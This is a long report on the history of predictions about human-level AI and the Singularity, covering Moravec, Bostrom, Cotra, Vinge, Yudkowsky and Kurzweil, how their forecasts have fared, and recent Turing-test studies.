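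In the paper, Bostrom gave "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, or by about 2033. Readers took this for a forecast. He explained in a later postscript that one could also make a case against it, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. That date has not yet arrived, but he never predicted it in the ordinary sense. In the years after the paper, Kurzweil brought similar curves to a much larger audience.

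### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computing a machine needs to run at the speed of a brain. But a modern AI system first has to be trained, which takes far more computing than answering a question. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that estimated the computing needed for training. She was predicting the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could meet this definition without matching people at everything.

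Nobody knows how much training such a system needs, so Cotra compared it with six quantities, most of them from biology. She called these quantities anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As much computing as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
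| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

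The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person reaches the age of 32 in about 10⁹ seconds, so the anchor is about 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, which is 10¹⁷ times as many. At Moravec's rate of progress, hardware would take 85 years to improve by that factor, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor.

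The neural-network anchors, which have most of the weight, calculate the training total differently. They multiply the computing the network does per second of experience by the number of training examples and the length of each example. Cotra based the computing per second on the size of the brain and estimated the number of examples from experiments with existing networks. The length of each example, called the "horizon", is how long the network has to act before its performance can be judged. A prediction of the next word can be judged almost immediately, but decisions about running a company might take a year to judge. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one hour multiplies the total by 3,600.

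Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the training. She assumed the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two or three years. She also assumed spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of American GDP. Her median was about 2050, and she thought reasonable people could defend medians from 2040 to 2080.

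Two years later she moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest, and that programming might need only short horizons. In a published discussion in November 2023, she put her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs thirteen years ahead, or around 2036. This is a different event, so the date isn't strictly comparable with 2040, but her predictions clearly moved earlier, while Good's and Moravec's had moved later. None of her median dates has arrived yet.

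### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's main argument, in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", is that the amount of computing the brain does doesn't determine how much an AI needs. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He says computers and brains use computations in very different ways, just as they use energy in very different ways. He thinks matching the brain's computing seems a better guide than matching its power only because people understand digestion and don't understand thought.

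In his view, the computing required depends on what the builders know. Builders with a deep understanding could manage with a modest computer, while those with almost none might need an astronomically large one to search for a mind as blindly as evolution did. Each discovery lowers the requirement by an amount that nobody can predict. He also found it suspicious that such forecasts so often put AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's did. He expected AI sooner than she did but refused to name a year, because he thinks doing so is harmful.

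Unlike extra electricity, extra computing often makes a program more capable. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, based his reply to the energy comparison on this difference. He argued that progress in AI comes from computing, human research and time. Since computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few, he thought computing probably explained more of the progress and deserved most of a forecaster's attention. Extra computing also helps researchers by letting them run more experiments.

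The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy didn't accept this. She pointed out that a constant number of researchers still produces a steady stream of new algorithms, so slow growth in the number of researchers doesn't mean that algorithms matter little. She asked whether ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point. If so, old programs would gain little from modern hardware, and new ones would do poorly on old hardware. Performance could still rise fairly smoothly as hardware and software improved together. Kosoy saw no reason why the relation between computing power and performance should stay smooth from one kind of algorithm to the next.

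Christiano offered measurements from chess. A program called Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A modern program could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computing, while hardware improvements since then had cut the cost of computing by a factor of well over a thousand. Hardware therefore mattered more for matching Fritz, but software mattered more for playing as well as the best programs of 2015, because no practical amount of computing would bring Fritz up to that level. Human-level AI resembles the harder goal, since nobody in 1988 or 2020 had a program that needed only a faster computer to reach it.

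Christiano also objected to the subtitle. To say that a method never works, one has to compare it with another, and he thought that forecasts like Moravec's had done well compared with the alternatives. The best evidence offered for "never" was a failed prediction for 2010 that Moravec hadn't made.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of Cotra's report than finding the exact year. He valued it as evidence that transformative AI was unlikely to be very far off, since even a wasteful approach would probably become affordable within the century. Yudkowsky denied that the report gave any upper limit, because nobody had shown that a brain-sized network trained by current methods would work. He was right that there was no proof, but many people in 2020 thought human-level AI was a century away, and the report gave them a good reason to reconsider.

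### What happened as computing grew

Events since 2020 have supported the view that computing drives progress in AI. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest model of 2025, more than a thousand times as many. Over roughly the same period AI went from getting multiplication wrong to writing research papers in mathematics. The systems are still large neural networks trained by the same general technique, and progress so far has not needed McCarthy's Newtons and Einsteins. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with having "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that networks become more capable as people make them larger and train them with more computing.

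Yudkowsky was right that the brain's computing power doesn't determine how much computing human-level AI needs. In 2022 Google trained a language model called PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Cotra's raw figure for a human lifetime, and it was nowhere near human level. Cotra had anticipated this, so she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Her more demanding anchors now look too high, because they require far more computing than anyone has used, yet Anthropic already credits its systems with about a quarter of its AI research.

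Algorithms also improved faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of roughly 30,000 in ten years, compared with 10 to 30 at Cotra's rate. This is the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, although it was steadier than his argument suggested. Cotra's median of 2050 was therefore probably too late, even if her anchors were sound.

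Moravec's date of 2028 may therefore be close. The *New York* profile says that he was right, although it calls his method crude and his estimate of the brain's computing power doubtful. That verdict is premature, because 2028 hasn't come. If human-level AI does arrive that year, it will almost certainly run in data centres that cost billions of dollars, whereas Moravec expected a $1,000 personal computer to be enough.

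## Vernor Vinge's essay and the mailing lists, 1993–2003

While Moravec was estimating when machines would match human intelligence, Vernor Vinge used similar hardware curves to predict when they would surpass it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, begins: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge wrote that the human era would end shortly after that.

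### Vinge's argument

Vinge compared the change to the arrival of human beings. Other animals solve new problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, which has to try out each solution on living creatures. People can run through the possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such simulations far faster than a brain would leave people as far behind as people had left the animals, and would set off the kind of runaway Good had described. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, because faster progress without it would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

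Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected linking people with computers to be much easier than building an AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He remarked that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He clearly didn't count that combination as superhuman, though a generous reader could.

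Vinge based the thirty years largely on the steady improvement of hardware, without calculating the figure. He reported on a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so that intelligent machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. These views don't fit together well, because if Moravec's slowest estimate was right, the hardware would only just match the brain in 2032, after the thirty years were over.

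The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge therefore added calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

### How Vinge's two claims have fared

The deadline for the first claim passed in March 2023, and the claim failed. The best AI systems could by then write fluent essays and working computer programs, but nobody had built anything with greater general intelligence than people or knew how to. Later in the paper, Vinge says he expects greater-than-human intelligence itself to be created within thirty years, and that didn't happen either. Because the first claim mentions only the "means", an admirer could still defend it if someone creates a superintelligence on computers that already existed in 2023.

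The second claim is half settled. As he expected, the Singularity did not happen before 2005, but his upper limit is the end of 2030. He gave no odds, so a Singularity in 2035 would show only that something he thought unlikely had happened. He probably had an earlier year in mind, because he also wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

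Vinge described what would happen if he was wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, but hardware kept improving.

In his 2003 notes on the paper, which appear in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he still called his range of dates reasonable. But he said he had missed the strongest argument against it, which was that people might build powerful enough computers and never manage to organize the software. He proposed a half-joking law for such a world, in which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount to what programs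 could do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software.

Vinge suggested watching progress with large software projects and the use of biological models in large parallel systems. The second trend turned out to matter more, given the later success of large neural networks.

### Hanson asks for reasons

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley, organized a critical discussion of Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' mailing list.

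Hanson asked why faster computers should make the whole world progress faster (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Before that, progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers still supplied too little of the world's total thinking power to matter, but would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the total would double only about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's runaway. That would still be much faster than the world economy, which takes around twenty years to double.

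Vinge replied by ranking the possible outcomes, though he called betting on them "really foolish now". He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff from a widely distributed network. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Quoting only his range of 2005 to 2030 therefore leaves out that he seriously considered it might never happen.

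Hanson gave up at this point, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the Singularity would come but wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them. That seems fair, because Vinge had given a trend and a judgement but no calculation that anyone could check.

Some of the amateurs on the list gave more definite dates. Dan Clemmensen, who designed data-communications equipment, had predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come no later than 2006. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, Clemmensen (2001) told the list that he still thought so. That October he wrote that members "stratify primarily by projected date", and placed himself at 2006, Yudkowsky at about 2008 and most mainstream projections between 2020 and 2050. A few months later he admitted that his date was "arbitrary", since he had just allowed ten years, but he still believed it. The prediction failed at the end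 of 2006. Another member thought the Singularity would most likely come slightly after 2020 and would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2050, a date that has not yet passed.

### Yudkowsky's shrinking doubling times

The best-known calculation from the lists is Yudkowsky's. In a short version posted in November 1996, he wrote that computer power would become infinite four years after computers doing research reached human equivalence. He developed the idea in an online essay that he was still revising in 2001 (Yudkowsky 2001, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*).

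Suppose that human engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AIs which think exactly as fast as people then take over the job. After two years they have computers that are twice as fast. The AIs run on these computers, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

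2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, and the speed is infinite at the end. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, so the word is literally correct here.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put the same idea into continuous form. He let W be the world's knowledge and V be computer speed, and assumed that V = exp(W), so that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V in suitable units. The solution is V = 1 / (T − t), which becomes infinite at a finite time T. In Yudkowsky's units, V = 4 / (4 − t), so speed is 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, as in his series.

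The series gives the length of the runaway but not its starting date. To find that date, Yudkowsky needed the year in which computers match the brain, which he calculated much as Moravec had. An early version of the essay, which Hanson (1998) quoted to the list in *Singularity*, gave about 2035. In a later version, whose opening Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that if one plugs in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021". That is the year of human equivalence, so the series, taken literally, puts the Singularity in 2025. Papworth was reminded of an old joke that, at current rates of growth, a third of the world's population would be Elvis impersonators by 2019.

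No runaway happened in 2021 or 2025, so the calculation failed. It wasn't really Yudkowsky's forecast, though, because by 2001 he expected the Singularity well before 2021. When Hanson challenged the passage in 1998, Yudkowsky replied that it illustrated positive feedback and was not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever, or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human engineers. He also thought the calculation was too pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence other than speed. Hanson answered that it was still by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages.

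Other readers took it literally too. In August 2001 Charles Hixson started the series from that March with a doubling time of 18 months. The series then added up to three years, so he concluded that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky told him that it was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could begin only once AIs as capable as human researchers existed. He expected the runaway to take a couple of weeks from then.

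The result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each one needs 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which adds up to eight years instead of four. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and the runaway never happens.

Damien Sullivan, another member, objected that engineers had long used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, so people had not produced the past doublings unaided. The tools had become faster with every generation, but the doubling time had not fallen sharply. The most likely explanation is that the work had also been getting harder, although human engineers were still doing much of it and may have been the bottleneck.

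### Eder's $3 million engineer

By 2003 some of the discussion had moved to SL4, another mailing list about the Singularity. On 20 January, in a thread about dating the end of the world as we know it, Dani Eder calculated a date from prices. His calculation survives in a reply by Michael LaTorra, who quoted it and then criticized it.

Eder reasoned that the Singularity would come when computers could design things more cheaply than people could. He valued a computer that did a design engineer's work around the clock at about $3 million. Such a machine would work more than four times as many hours as an employee with a forty-hour week. He put the brain at 100 to 100,000 trillion operations per second, the same range as Bostrom's. Dividing $3 million by those figures gives the price at which the computer becomes worth buying:

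- $30,000 per trillion operations per second if the brain is at the low end
- $30 per trillion if it is at the high end

Eder expected these prices in five and twenty years, in 2008 and 2023. He added seven years for businesses to put the machines to use, which gave a range of 2015 to 2030. He allowed fifteen years for a thousandfold fall in price, which is ten halvings, so he assumed that the price would halve every year and a half, much as Moravec did. His range is wide entirely because he didn't know how much the brain computes.

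Hardware prices fell on the schedule Eder expected. The game consoles of November 2020 cost roughly $40 to $50 per trillion operations per second at their peak speed, already close to the harder threshold he expected in 2023. But Eder had also assumed that the software would be ready as soon as the hardware was, and none of the consoles could do an engineer's job. The seven years he allowed were only for deploying finished machines. The prediction as a whole is open until the end of 2030.

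LaTorra liked the economic approach but thought the inputs too uncertain to narrow down the date. He suspected, for example, that the new machines might come into use much faster than personal computers had. He suggested genetic programming, in which programs improve designs by imitating mutation and natural selection, as a better indicator. Researchers had used it to duplicate 15 patented electronic circuits, six of them patented since January 2000. Unlike Eder's prices, these results were evidence of what machines could design, but LaTorra didn't derive a year from them.

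### Yudkowsky's plans and his forecasts

Yudkowsky wanted to bring the Singularity about himself, so many of the dates in his early writing are targets rather than predictions. In June 1999 he told the Extropians that a futurist sees possibilities and "a Singularitarian sees goals". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010, with 2005 "being preferable", and said that this was not the most likely date. He feared that weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, could wipe out life on Earth, and he wanted a self-improving AI to exist first. He therefore based the target on how soon the danger might arrive rather than on how long AI would take to build.

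| Date | Where he gave it | Years | What they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | Message to the Extropians | 2020; 2005 | What he expected if others were in charge; what he would like |
| 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | 2010; 2005 | Target; preferred target |
| May 2001 | *Staring into the Singularity* | 2005; about 2008 | What he would like; when his institute hoped to finish |
| October 2001 | Message to the Extropians | 2005–2020 | Forecast, with nine-tenths of the probability |
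| January 2002 | Message to the Extropians | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Forecast |

The year 2005 appears in every row, but Yudkowsky never forecast that the Singularity would happen then. In the 2001 essay he denied "projecting" a date and said he had a "target date". He would have liked 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of achieving it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, but nobody gave him the money. His Singularity Institute hoped to finish in "2008 or so". A later list of predictors by the writer Kevin Kelly leaves out these conditions and gives only "Yudkowsky: 2005".

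People on the list also got Yudkowsky's dates wrong. In January 2002 one member told him that he had always thought of him as the person who predicted a sudden Singularity in 2006. Yudkowsky couldn't remember saying so, and three days later he said Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who had given that date.

Yudkowsky made real forecasts, and they were wrong. In October 2001 he described a curve that peaked in 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that there would be no nuclear war or similar upheaval and that the Singularity Institute would exist, and both conditions held. He later explained that he had started with a guess of 2008 to 2015 and widened it until dates outside the range seemed unlikely. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss one in ten such ranges, so this failure counts against him more than a missed median would, but it is limited evidence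 by itself. He also gave a range of 2005 to 2025 for a world without an organized effort, and that has now passed too. The day after describing the curve, he called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd", while allowing that he could be wrong.

Plans to build AI influenced the forecasts. When asked in January 2001 why his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then 2008, Yudkowsky said the main reason was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, because neurons fire only about 200 times a second and he thought the brain needed so many of them mainly to make up for their slowness. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that change alone brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years. The rest of the shift depended on faster progress elsewhere, especially in nanotechnology,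 and on his confidence in his own design, which nobody else could check.

Yudkowsky eventually rejected much of this. In December 2004 he admitted that he had been wrong to think superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent, a belief that had made an early Singularity look safer than it was. He later asked readers of his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he doesn't share. He also says there that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. The disavowal covers the 2021 calculation, the targets and the forecasts of October 2001, but not the range he repeated in January 2002, which expired at the end of 2020.

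## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil has kept his dates, unlike Yudkowsky, who disowned his early ones. Kurzweil is an American inventor who built a reading machine for the blind and an early music synthesizer, and later joined Google. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted human-level AI for 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted the Singularity for 2045. He also made hundreds of shorter-range predictions, which other people have been able to grade.

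### The law of accelerating returns

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says he began collecting figures on technology about thirty years earlier because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. He concluded that the price, speed and capacity of information technologies improve exponentially, and so steadily that wars and recessions don't disrupt the trend. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

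Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. Any one kind of hardware follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Researchers respond to the approaching limit by finding a replacement, which starts a new S-curve. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors.

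The economist John Quiggin called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's case for human-level AI, in a 2005 review reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). Kurzweil considers this a misconception. He counts integrated circuits as only the fifth kind of computing hardware since the American census of 1890, and he expected three-dimensional chips to continue the trend after them.

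He also claims that the growth is "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time gets shorter. By his reckoning, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years around 1900 and every year by 2000. The law covers only information technologies. When critics asked why razors hadn't gone from four blades to eight, he answered that shavers are not yet an information technology. He thinks medicine became one when biologists sequenced the human genome, so he expects exponential progress there too.

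### How he gets to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil arrived at 2029 by using Moravec's method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $4,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019, and the software to follow about ten years later from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so he thought researchers would soon see how each region worked and copy it.

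The exact year comes partly from the layout of the book, which describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil says he specified his predictions by decades, so 2029 originally meant something closer to "the end of the 2020s".

The 2045 date comes from a comparison with the whole human race. In the 2005 book he put a brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, so ten billion people have 10²⁶ between them. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computers. A year's production would then come to

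(10¹² / 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ operations per second,

which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. For $1,000 to go from buying one brain's worth of computing in about 2020 to buying 10²⁶ operations per second in 2045, its computing power has to double 33 times in 25 years, or once every nine months. The calculation therefore needs the doubling time to keep getting shorter.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that Kurzweil's argument doesn't explain why the Singularity should happen at a billion times human capacity. By his own figures, a year's production of computers would match all human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that wouldn't transform the world. This objection is serious because the choice of multiple determines the date. If computing power doubles every year, choosing a thousand instead of a billion would bring the Singularity forward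 by about twenty years. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's output of machines with the total stock of brains, when he should compare stocks. This matters much less because, if output doubles every year, all the machines ever built amount to at most twice the latest year's output, so the date moves by about a year.

### What he says now

Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian report, he expects computers to reach human-level intelligence in 2029. He also predicts that microscopic robots will enter the brain through its capillaries during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a million times by merging with machines.

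He was still giving the same dates in 2026, according to press reports. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a Russian article from March, reports that he expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029. It also credits him with the much stronger claim that computers will do everything people do, only better and faster. The article doesn't say when or where he made the remarks it quotes. In September, itmania.hu's Hungarian report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* also said he stood by 2029 and 2045.

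### Grades from 94% to 7%

Most of the grading concerns the predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Early in 2010 Kurzweil told a blogger that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely or essentially correct. In his essay later that year he counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get the 86% that admirers still quote.

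He used "essentially correct" mostly to mean that a prediction would come true within a few years. For example, he had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and he counted that prediction as essentially correct because IBM was building one for 2012.

Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote a study of famous AI predictions, asked volunteers to do the grading instead. He divided the passages about 2009 into 172 predictions, and each volunteer rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that his nine volunteers were about evenly split. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

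In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who gave 3,078 ratings in all. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the distribution:

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

All the volunteers who rated them agreed that five of the statements were false. These five described virtual reality so convincing that people could feel it or mistake it for a physical presence. The best-scoring statement was that society would still have an underclass. The two statements that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019 but came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

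In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of several futurists and gave Kurzweil 7%. He took Kurzweil's predictions from a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%, and gave credit only for those that were true as written.

| Grader | Predictions | Counted as right | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
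| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

Luu also objected to how people read Armstrong's second result. The 12% is the share of all ratings that were "true", and volunteers could skip statements, so it doesn't mean that 12% of the statements were true. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". He is right about what the figure means, but averaging pulls both high and low scores towards the middle. Only 32 statements, or 30%, came out as clearly false by the same method.

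The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer for the 2009 grading marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would not change. A grader who treated the sentence as one prediction would have marked it wrong.

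No percentage in the table is a definitive measure of his accuracy, but the volunteers' results are the most informative because many people with no stake in the answer rated the same statements. Their ratings suggest that somewhat under half of his ten-year predictions and about a quarter of his twenty-year ones came true, at least roughly. This is a respectable record, since many of the predictions were bold, but it is far below 86%.

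### Were three-dimensional chips "commonly used" in 2009?

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits on top of each other, would be "commonly used" by 2009. He graded this prediction as true, but the science journalist John Rennie graded it as false in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

Rennie and Kurzweil hardly disagree about the facts. Rennie called three-dimensional chips a niche product, found in some memory, image sensors and a few other devices. He cited a 2008 market survey projecting that by 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest of the semiconductor market. Kurzweil defended himself with a projection of 6% of the whole market by 2015. Early in 2010 he had told a critic that "many if not most" chips then in production were three-dimensional, but in the essay he narrowed this claim to image sensors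 and tiny mechanical devices.

Rennie's verdict is better, since most readers would take the prediction to be about chips in general. Rennie also expected the chips to become widespread within a few years, and they did. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were likewise right about the direction but too early. Being early is a minor fault in a description of future gadgets, but it matters a great deal when the date is the point of the prediction.

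### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They made the bet through the Long Now Foundation and put up $20,000, which will go with interest to a charity of the winner's choice.

Turing left many details of his test open, and Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, printed the rules that the two men agreed. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and one neutral. It picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge then exchanges text messages for two hours with each foil and two hours with the computer, so a full set of interviews takes 24 hours. The computer can invent a life story, and it has to do two things to pass:

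- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

A session includes at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify whether the computer has to pass all of them, so the committee would have to decide. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he pays for it or raises the money.

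Kurzweil has applied the rules strictly so far. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the Eugene Goostman program lacking when its makers claimed it had passed, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. He is less strict about what losing would mean. In his 2010 essay he imagined a computer failing in 2029 and passing in 2033, and said that Kapor would then deserve the money but his own vision would still be "essentially correct". Under this report's rules, that outcome would be a failed prediction, although a near miss would still be impressive after thirty years.

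### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since done well in controlled tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time when the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which didn't have the persona instructions, 21% of the time, slightly less often than the 1960s chatbot ELIZA (23%). The instructions therefore probably made a large difference.

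Interrogators were therefore right only 27% of the time with GPT-4.5, far below the 70% limit in Turing's prediction for 2000.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. They argued that no machine had passed a test that followed Turing's instructions precisely, so they tested a GPT-4 model while following those instructions as closely as possible. Only one participant mistook the machine for a person. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature, but their test is weak evidence about newer models or machines given better instructions for acting human.

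In September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context* reported a test in Finnish, a language in which the researchers had expected a machine to do worse. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Their score, which is right verdicts minus wrong ones divided by the number of games, was 1/36, or about 0.03, where zero means guessing. The model therefore passed by the criterion the researchers had registered in advance. But with only 36 games, the true score could plausibly be as high as about 0.35, which would mean that judges were right roughly twice as often as they were wrong.

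None of these tests meets the terms of the wager, because the committee didn't run them and they didn't use the required format. The biggest difference is probably the length of the interviews. The wager requires two hours, 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen allowed, which gives a judge time to teach the machine something new, change the subject and check later whether it has learned. Current systems are weak at this kind of learning. However, Jones and Bergen found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the real humans, which suggests that the ranking rule may not be much of an obstacle.

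As of September 2025, the 524 people who had answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Metaculus, 2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### What gadgets and prices say about human-level AI

Some of Kurzweil's successful predictions were easier than they look, including those about portable computers and the internet that his admirers often cite as reasons to trust him on 2029. In 1990 he forecast computers connected to worldwide libraries and databases, but IEEE Spectrum points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

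A more basic problem is that a trend in prices is enough to forecast gadgets, but forecasting human-level AI also requires a reason to think cheaper hardware will lead to the necessary software. His prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 seems to be the only success that connects the two, but Deep Blue, the computer that did it, could do little else.

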